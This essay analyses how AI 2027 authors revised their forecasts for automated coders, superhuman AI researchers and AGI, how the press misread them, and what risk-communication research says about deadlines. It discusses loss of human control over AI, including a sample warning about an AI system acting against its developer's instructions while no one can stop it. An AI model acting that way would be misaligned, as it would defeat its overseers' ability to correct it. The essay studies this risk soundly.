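The AI Futures Project dates its forecasts and gives reasons for them, so outsiders can tell how much of most revisions came from elapsed time, new evidence or changed reasoning. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario of how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the result. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay about the doctor and the rising doses, helped with the writing but takes no credit for the forecast. His launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

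When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that something will have happened.

### Three milestones

The group has forecast several milestones, which headlines often confuse. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would make the human researchers dispensable too. The group defines AGI, which it also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who expects an AC in 2028 and AGI in 2030 has forecast two different milestones, so the later date is not a postponement of the earlier one.

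The table lists the milestones separately. The AGI medians up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the April changes come from its *Q1 2026 timelines update*. The August dates for an AC come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median | Main reasons given |
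|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | Models of progress in coding, with an allowance for their flaws |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – | Slower progress than in the scenario; a new model, released in December 2025 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | – | Faster progress in coding |
| AC | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | The new model |
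| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in task lengths; the skill of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Two new methods of extrapolation |
| SAR | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – | The same update |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

### Sorting the revisions up to August 2026

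The median date forecast for an event moves later as time passes without the event happening, even if nobody learns anything else. If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait stays the same, so the date moves a month later for every month that passes. If the hazard rate is rising, the date moves by less. Elapsed time can therefore explain part of a move to a later date, but a move to an earlier date must have another cause, strong enough to outweigh the effect of elapsed time.

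| Revision of Kokotajlo's median | Change | Time alone, constant hazard | New evidence | Changed model or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, April 2025 to January 2026 | 29 months later | 9 months later | Progress slower than in the scenario | The AI Futures Model replaced the 2025 models |
| AC, January to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | 3 months later | New AI models continued the fast trend in task lengths | A lower bar for an AC |
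| AC, April to August 2026 | About 7 months earlier | 4 months later | Staff surveys on coding speed; company revenue | Three methods instead of one; forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| SAR, August to November 2026 | At least a year earlier | 3 months later | METR's report | Several simpler extrapolations alongside the model |

The nine months in the first row are probably too many. Kokotajlo can't have thought AGI at all likely during 2025, so its absence that year told him little, and a shift of two or three months is more realistic. He moved his median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt, who had made his own cut from 25% to 15% because an expected jump in progress hadn't happened. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland's reasons had more to do with modelling. He moved his forecast from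 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model, and to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model.

Evidence and reasoning are harder to separate in April 2026, because a new AI model led Kokotajlo to change an assumption. He had assumed that an AC must manage tasks that take people three years, with an 80% success rate. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The group also switched to a revised version of METR's measurements, in which task lengths grew faster.

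The April post lists one minor change "due to passage of time", a new estimate of how much AI was currently speeding up coding. Failing to update this estimate can push a forecast later. In the simplest of the August methods, Kokotajlo supposed that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. If he repeats the calculation three months later and progress has kept to the trend, the speed-up is about 2.5-fold and the forecast is still May 2028. If he forgets to raise the speed-up from 2, the forecast slips to August 2028, even though progress has been as fast as he expected.

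In August the AI Futures Project also decided that all its forecasts from then on would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Any author who had previously allowed for government intervention would have given an earlier date after this change, even without new evidence.

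Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task lengths, coding speed and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an AC, and he became slightly more confident. Their agreement should count for somewhat less because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views when choosing inputs.

### How the press read the longer dates

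The new model appeared in December 2025, and within days newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed. The headline of Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) means that AI is not advancing fast enough and the apocalypse must be postponed. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, which relays an article in The Guardian, also describes the destruction of humanity as "postponed". In Japan, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) put the delay at about four years.

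The four years run from 2027, previously the most likely year, to May 2031, a date the new model produced for the AC. The AI Futures Project objected that articles of this kind compared a mode, the single most likely date, with a figure based on median inputs. Several articles also treated the default date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median for an AC was late 2029. His median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, not four. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

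The mode of a forecast can come long before its median, because progress can take much longer than expected but cannot finish before the forecast is made. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. A lognormal curve, a standard shape for waiting times with a long tail, fits all three dates closely. Its mode is March 2027, about eight months before the median. A reporter who cited the mode one day and the median the next could therefore report an eight-month delay when Kokotajlo's forecast had not changed.

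The median and the peak also respond differently to the passage of time. On this curve, three months without an AC move the median about two weeks later, but the peak stays in March 2027 until that month has passed. A group that publishes only its most likely year can therefore leave it unchanged for a long time while its median moves later, as it should.

Dnes.bg reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of such forecasts, called the scenario a work of fiction and dismissed several of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. If he is right, the authors had little basis for naming any year, and changing it by two or three years would not help. The same article quotes the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who said that many others had moved their forecasts later over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. The AI 2027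 authors' next three revisions were all towards earlier dates.

### METR's estimate and the 1.7-fold speed-up

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

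The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could include unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 without the newest of these models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

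METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not have kept it going for so long. METR guessed that AI's help with research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

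The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra asking for much more concrete evidence.

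Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it implied AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. (If speed-ups multiply, four-fifths of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. In August, the group had judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the spring, it had estimated that AI was speeding up research only 17% as much as the scenario called for, according to a passage quoted on the blog Second Thoughts.

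Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up this large by November had a probability of under 4%. The group responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's figures. This is the conditionalization rule introduced at the start, applied to simulations. Among the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 made the dates later, because it implied slower growth than those futures usually had.

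Filtering in this way assumes that the 1.7 is correct. But when a noisy measurement indicates something that a forecaster gave less than a 4% chance, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who started at 4% should then be only 20% confident that the speed-up is real. The model behind the 4% may also be wrong. If the same person had given 10% credence to a rival model in which such a speed-up was 40% likely, they should be 33% confident. At the bottom of METR's range, with a total speed-up of 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, so there would be little to explain.

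Besides using the filtered model, the authors extrapolated AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, and got July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity to mid-2028. These methods give fairly similar dates, though most rely on data from one company. All the authors concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2028 in April 2025, so the group's forecasts had moved later by years and then most of the way back.

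The revision also affected their view of the danger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as writing that he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

### What three months alone would have done

On 16 August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, which was 869 days away. By 10 November, 86 days had passed and 783 remained. Assuming a constant hazard and no other news, the chance of no SAR by the deadline would have risen from 0.5 to 0.5 to the power 783 ÷ 869, or 0.536, so his estimate should have fallen to about 46%.

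The next table adds the chance by the end of 2027. The 50% is Kokotajlo's published August figure, and the 33% follows from it only if the hazard is constant.

| Estimate for a SAR | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | 33% | 50% |
| 10 November, with no other news | 28% | 46% |
| 10 November, as published | Above 50% | Higher still |

For the chance to rise from 28% to above 50%, the news since August must have been at least 2.5 times as likely if a SAR was coming by the end of 2027 as if it was not. But a constant hazard poorly describes a technology that has to pass through earlier stages. If the hazard instead grew with the square of the time since August, the three months would have lowered the 50% by less than a tenth of a point. The August chance for the end of 2027 would then have been only 13%, and the news would have had to be about seven times as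 likely. Under either assumption, elapsed time took away about five points at most, while the evidence added more than 20.

The size of the revision is also consistent with the rule that a forecaster's expected change is zero. Suppose Kokotajlo knew in August that a speed-up of 1.7 would raise his estimate from 50% to 90%, and he gave that speed-up a 4% chance. He should then have expected his estimate to average 48.3% in the other 96% of cases.

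### Overdue or overdone

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was surprised that METR's report had surprised people. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks anyone who revised a forecast heavily because of the report had made a mistake earlier. Staff at the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecasts because he had already made the major ones.

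A large revision doesn't prove the earlier forecast was wrong, since even a perfect forecaster will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 4% chance. Mowshowitz's argument from the dates is stronger. The system card came out after the August forecast, so that forecast could not have used it, but it was public for weeks before the group revised anything. Some of the November change therefore reflects evidence that was available in September. Forecasts published every few months will always combine evidence in this way, and a reader who sees only the publication dates may mistake one large revision for a sudden turn in events.

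Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at not far under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes both the direction and the size of the change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with what companies have published about the work their staff give to AI. At Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent is about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam concludes that the original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

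If a gap of that size stays constant, it is less damaging to the forecasts than it looks. A factor of 100 is under seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, delaying the forecasts by a fixed amount will not correct them.

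According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they also found that each unit of progress has been getting more expensive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but training compute is only one of the things that companies buy, so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to.

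Naam's figures do not refute METR's either. METR measured well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam's data cover messier requests from staff at OpenAI and Google. AI could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks and much more slowly on messy ones, in which case the date of a SAR depends on how much of a researcher's job is messy. Anthropic has not released comparable month-by-month figures, which would help settle the question.

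## How people understand risks stated with a deadline

Readers can misunderstand a deadline even when the forecaster states it precisely. Some of the confusion comes from the press. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, for example, reported the AI 2027 team's later dates as a delay to the end of the world. People also misread forecasts that come straight from scientists. Psychologists have studied this using forecasts of volcanic eruptions, earthquakes and car accidents. None of these experiments was about AI, so how far they apply to AI warnings depends on how similar the risks are.

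### Volcanoes and earthquakes

In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to a volcanic eruption in Auckland. One practice bulletin gave a 25–50% chance of an eruption within 24 hours and a 75–90% chance within 48 hours. Afterwards, participants disagreed about whether a 50% chance was low or called for immediate action.

*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) therefore tested how people read forecasts like these. Its online survey had 179 respondents, of whom 92 were scientists and 85 worked in emergency management and related jobs. In one question, set on 1 January of year 1, volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption "in the next 10 years". For a randomly chosen half of the respondents, the wording was "within" instead of "in". Respondents rated the likelihood of an eruption in years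 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 on a seven-step scale from "extremely unlikely" (1) to "virtually certain" (7).

| | "In the next 10 years" | "Within the next 10 years" |
|---|---|---|
| Rated year 10 as more likely than year 1 | 23 people | 16 people |
| Rated the two years the same | 45 people | 48 people |
| Rated year 1 as more likely than year 10 | 6 people | 8 people |
| Average rating for year 1 | 4.60 | 4.71 |
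| Average rating for year 10 | 5.12 | 4.89 |

Most people rated an eruption as equally likely in the two years, but those who didn't tended to rate it as more likely in the later one. This tendency was statistically significant only for "in the next", so Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within the next" might reduce it, though they called the result preliminary. The evidence that the two wordings differ is weak. Among people who rated the years differently, 23 of 29 favoured year 10 with "in the next" and 16 of 24 did with "within the next", a gap that could easily arise by chance.

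About six in ten respondents rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. On the scale that the survey borrowed from the UN's climate panel, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. But at a constant hazard, a 68–88% chance over ten years is only 11–19% a year, which counts as "unlikely" on that scale. Many respondents seem to have applied the ten-year figure to a single year. Some of those who overestimated the risk in year 1 still ranked it below the risk in year 10.

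Doyle and colleagues treated equal ratings for years 1 and 10 as correct, which they are if the hazard is constant and the volcano has not erupted before year 10. Seen from year 1, however, the chance that the first eruption comes in year 10 is only 3% or 4%, because the volcano will probably have erupted by then. Either way, a constant hazard gives no reason to rate year 10 higher than year 1.

It may be reasonable to expect more of the danger from AI to come later. If the hazard grows as the square of time, the first year accounts for a thousandth of the ten-year cumulative hazard and the last year for 27%. Someone who reads Hubinger's "within the next decade" and thinks mainly of the 2030s may be making the same mistake as the volcano respondents, or may agree with Alexander that the danger is growing, since Hubinger's sentence is compatible with both.

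In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found the same pattern over much shorter periods, of less than a week, which matter most for emergency warnings. The phrase "within the next" did not help over these periods, and scientists' judgements did not differ significantly from other people's. A warning about the next few months falls between the periods the two studies tested, so a forecaster can't count on the word "within" to make the near risk clear.

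*Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020) found that people were less biased towards expecting an aftershock late in the week when a weekly forecast included an "anchoring" statement about a nearer period, such as the next 24 hours. The bias remained when a forecast mentioned seven days and then a year. According to NZ Herald, which put the sample at around 200 people, the lead author worried that people who discount the nearest days will "delay getting prepared or taking actions".

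The link between misjudging the timing and delaying preparations is less certain. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, showed expert forecasts to 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch. The participants judged the risk of a Wellington earthquake to be higher towards the end of a 50-year period, but their likelihood of preparing stayed constant throughout the period.

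Participants' estimates of the risk of a large aftershock in Christchurch rose at first and then levelled off, but aftershocks become less frequent with time. *The U.S. Geological Survey's Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts* (2025) gives the rule that the first day of a sequence has about ten times as many aftershocks as the tenth. McClure and colleagues suggest that people interpret forecasts using their own theories of how a danger develops. People presumably do the same with AI, where one reader may imagine a sudden takeover and another a gradual decline in human influence.

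Confusion about time periods can affect decisions as well as ratings. In another experiment, Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town near a volcano. Many misunderstood how the stated probability related to the period, and more people chose to evacuate in the scenario where an eruption was less likely. Comparing probabilities over different periods can be hard without a calculation. A 70% chance within ten days sounds worse than a 40% chance within three, but if the risk is the same each day, the first is about 11% a day and the second about 16%.

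### Trips, years and lifetimes

The same danger can seem trivial or serious depending on the length of the period considered. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, those risks add up to about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

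They thought people might ignore a risk if its probability fell below some level, however bad the outcome. In an earlier experiment, people playing a farm-management game could insure against five hazards that had the same average cost. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of a loss that would cost them the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Quoting the risk over a lifetime might therefore give a probability high enough for people to act on.

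The researchers tested this idea on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. One group read the risks per trip and the other over 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the second expected to wear one more. Support for mandatory seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

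However, the two groups also read different advice. The group that read the risks per trip read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the other group read that wearing them was "quite important". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of stating the risks over different periods from the effect of the advice.

Later studies looked at behaviour. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, divided 285 people into eight groups, most of which saw or heard a short film or radio message. Some messages warned that one person in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. In the groups that received these warnings, more people reported increasing their seat-belt use than reported decreasing it, by 8 to 29 percentage points. But the difference was also 14 points in a group that saw a film about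 drunk driving that did not mention seat belts, and each group had only about 35 people. Observed seat-belt use rose during the study, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any particular message.

*Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages on Observed Safety* (Waller, Li and colleagues, 1983) described a larger study with more discouraging results. Participants attended three sessions, where observers recorded whether they were wearing seat belts when they arrived and left. They also phoned in 15 times to hear their message again. One group's message used the one-in-three figure. None of the seat-belt messages had any observable effect on use, though a local seat-belt campaign that began three weeks before the study might have affected the results. By contrast, a British law had recently raised seat-belt use from between 30% and 40% to at least 95%.

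The period also matters when the forecast gives no number. In a 2004 study of health risks, Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon found that people felt more at risk when told that a hazard strikes "every day" rather than "every year". This is compatible with the finding of Slovic and colleagues, because lengthening the period from a trip to a lifetime raised the stated probability, whereas changing "every year" to "every day" made the danger seem nearer.

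Someone who wants to alarm or reassure people about AI can likewise choose the period over which to state the risk. If the risk of catastrophe is a steady 10% per decade, it is also about 1 in 35,000 per day, 1% per year and 41% over 50 years. All four figures are accurate, but the daily figure might encourage people to ignore the danger, and the 50-year figure might make them think it is closer than it is.

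*Distributing epistemic and practical risks* argues that choosing the period for a disaster scenario is partly a judgement about values. Its example is the seawall at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The designers recognised that an earthquake as large as the one in 2011 was possible, but a higher wall would have cost more, and such an earthquake may have seemed far in the future. A government choosing between a five-year and a fifty-year estimate of AI risk would also have to decide how much to spend now on a danger that might come later.

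The seat-belt studies are only a partial guide to the effect of changing the time period in an AI warning. Drivers can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt, but individuals can do little to protect themselves from a loss of control over AI. Warnings about AI mostly aim to change what companies and governments do, so the rise in support for mandatory protection may be more relevant than the lack of change in drivers' habits. But that rise comes from one small study that presented the numbers together with advice.

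### Experts and the form of the question

People who forecast for a living also have trouble with time periods. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, surveyed scientists at volcano observatories about the volcanoes they worked on. The researchers asked for the chance of a major eruption within 3, 30 and 300 years. They also asked within how many years an eruption was certain, and within how many its chance was at least 50:50.

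Of the 70 scientists whose answers the researchers could compare, 71% contradicted themselves at least once. Ten gave a higher chance of an eruption within 3 years than within 30, which can't be right because the longer period includes the shorter one. They may have taken the second question to be about the years after an eruption they already expected. Fourteen gave the same chance for all three periods, which was consistent for those who thought an eruption was certain within 3 years. Some scientists also gave a later date for a 50:50 chance of an eruption than for certainty.

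Many of the contradictions went in the same direction. When Donovan and colleagues compared the chances with the 50:50 dates, 32 scientists had given chances that were too low for their dates, and five had given chances that were too high. For example, a scientist might put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 10 over 300 years, then give a 50:50 chance within 20 years. Donovan and colleagues suggest that scientists may have been reluctant to write "1 chance in 1", or may have found it harder to work with a period someone else had chosen. The researchers could not tell whether the chances or the dates were closer to the truth. The scientists' confidence was generally unrelated to how consistent their answers were.

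Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, have found a difference in the same direction. Researchers' answers tend to imply later dates when they are asked how likely AI is to reach a milestone by a given year than when they are asked for the year by which AI will have a given probability of reaching it. Some of the difference between two AI forecasts may come from the wording, so someone comparing them should check which question each forecaster answered.

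The problem also affects Moss's method of inferring a hazard's shape from two forecasts. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and, when asked for the date by which the risk reaches 50%, says 20 years from now. At a constant hazard, a 10% risk per decade would take about 66 years to reach 50%. Both answers could be right if the hazard is growing quickly (k would be about 2.7). But the researcher might also have given an earlier date because the second question asked for a date. Asking for the probability within ten years and again within twenty would avoid mixing the two kinds of question.

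Some forecasters give almost the same probability for an event whether the deadline is three months away or six. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One group of ordinary forecasters put the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months at 40%, and another group put the chance within six months at 41%. At a constant hazard, a 40% chance over three months becomes 64% over six. The project's best forecasters did much better, giving 15% for three months and 24% for six, close to the 28% that a constant hazard would imply.

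Someone who makes this error will also update badly as time passes, because an estimate that hardly depends on the length of the period will hardly fall as the remaining time shrinks. A forecaster who would say 10% for any period from five to ten years would put the risk by 2036 at 10% in 2026 and still at 10% in 2031, without thinking that the danger had grown. Asking them about several periods at once might reveal the problem before the five years had passed.

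### When the warned-of event doesn't happen

Most warnings about unlikely disasters are not followed by a disaster, even when issuing them was the right decision. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of losses if a volcano erupted. Evacuating is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of an eruption is above 2%. Officials who evacuate at a 5% chance are therefore right to do so, even though there will be no eruption in 19 out of 20 such cases.

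The right probability threshold for a warning also depends on how many people are exposed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic* considers two New Zealand volcanoes, Ruapehu and Whakaari. About 10,000 people a day visit Ruapehu at the height of the ski season, while Whakaari averaged about 70 a day when it was open. The study's model uses a fixed loss for each missed eruption, but a proposed extension would let the loss vary with the season or the number of visitors. For AI, the loss from a missed warning would probably grow as people gave AI systems more control over important institutions, so a lower probability might justify action later.

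False alarms can also do harm if people stop listening to warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. The comparison can't show directly that people ignored the warnings, but that is the most natural explanation.

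Laboratory evidence suggests that slightly reducing false alarms may not help much. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more reliably.

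A probability also limits how much trust a forecaster should lose when nothing happens. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster and a sceptic who sees no danger are equally likely to be right. The forecaster warns of a 20% risk within a year, and the year passes safely. By Bayes' rule, the reader's credence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 44%. But if the warning contained no number and the reader took it to mean 90%, the reader's credence would fall to 9%. The forecaster would lose most of their credibility because of a number they never gave. (The earlier example of the doctor and the rising doses explains why a cautious warning can survive several safe steps.)

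The tornado results probably don't transfer directly to AI. People in tornado areas hear many warnings and soon learn whether each was right, so they can judge the warning system by its record. Warnings about losing control of AI cover months or years, come from people with different views, and concern an event that people may not notice at first. Even without a long record of false alarms, a reader might distrust every forecaster after one person's date passes, or might forget the date.

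A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If governments stop AI development because of a warning and no catastrophe follows, that is weak evidence about whether the warning was right. A volcano warning is easier to check, because evacuating a town doesn't affect whether the volcano erupts. For a fair test of an AI warning, a forecaster has to say in advance what would happen without a slowdown and how likely a slowdown is.

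### Rewriting a warning about the next year

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland posted that he was "very worried" that people could lose control of their future "within 3-12 months". The post, which thezvi reproduces, was a personal reaction, not a formal forecast. The AI Futures Project's longer update was more precise, but many people will have seen only the post and will have to guess several things it doesn't specify.

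In the first replies, one user asked whether people who spoke of "losing control" were imagining something definite, such as AIs preventing humans from shutting them down, and wondered whether it might already have happened three months earlier. A poster called roon, who works at OpenAI, replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. The two could happen years apart. A useful forecast needs an event that people could recognise, even if that means leaving out a hidden loss of control and estimating its probability separately.

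The post also has no probability. "Very worried" could reflect a 5% chance of something terrible or an 80% chance. Replacing it with "likely" or "unlikely" wouldn't solve the problem. When Doyle and colleagues asked people to translate seven such terms into percentages, only 42% of their best estimates fell within the ranges that the UN's climate panel had assigned. For "virtually certain", officially above 99%, just 5% did. (The researchers suspect that the sliding scale in their survey made extreme answers harder to give.)

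The period "within 3-12 months" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the danger begins in February 2027, that Lifland was unsure when it would come but thought February the earliest plausible date, or that it could come at any time in the next year. The volcano experiments suggest that some readers will think mainly of the end of the period. The Cook Strait study suggests that giving a separate figure for the next few weeks or months could help, although it didn't help in the year-long forecast.

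Earthquake forecasters at USGS already give the chance of an aftershock above a given size within the next day, week, month and year, and update the figures as the sequence continues. In its guide, USGS tells officials to explain that a forecast is not a prediction of exactly what will happen, and to include advice on how people can protect themselves.

Here is how a forecaster who shared Lifland's worry might write it. The numbers are invented and are not Lifland's estimates:

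> If the leading AI companies do not deliberately slow down, I think there is a 20% chance that by 10 November 2027 an AI system will be acting against its developer's instructions and neither the developer nor any government will be able to stop it. I put the chance at 1% by 10 February, 5% by 10 May and 11% by 10 August. I will review these numbers on 10 February, or earlier if a leading company pauses development or outside evaluators publish new evidence about the pace of progress. I think companies should pause now.

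This is longer than Lifland's sentence and less likely to spread on social media. People could also still disagree about whether an AI was acting against instructions, or whether a government could have stopped it but chose not to. The forecaster could reduce those disputes by naming someone to judge, as forecasting websites do. A number will not make everyone react the same way, as the Auckland exercise showed, so the forecaster also says what they want companies to do.

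A risk estimate also depends on whether it assumes a deliberate slowdown. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk over the year at 20% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Their overall estimate is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%. A government deciding whether to order a slowdown needs the 20% and 5% figures, while a reader who wants to know how dangerous the year will be needs the 15.5%.

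Anyone can use the dates in the rewritten warning to calculate how it should change if there is no slowdown, no other news and no sign of the event. The table assumes that people would notice the event at once.

| If it has not happened by | Chance in the next three months | Chance by 10 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 February 2027 | 4% | 19% |
| 10 May 2027 | 6% | 16% |
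| 10 August 2027 | 10% | 10% |

After each quiet quarter in these figures, the chance of losing control by the deadline is lower, but the chance of losing it in the next three months is higher. A reader who saw only the last column might relax just as the most dangerous period began.

The review date also stops the deadline from moving unnoticed, as it would if the forecaster simply repeated "within 3-12 months" in February 2027.
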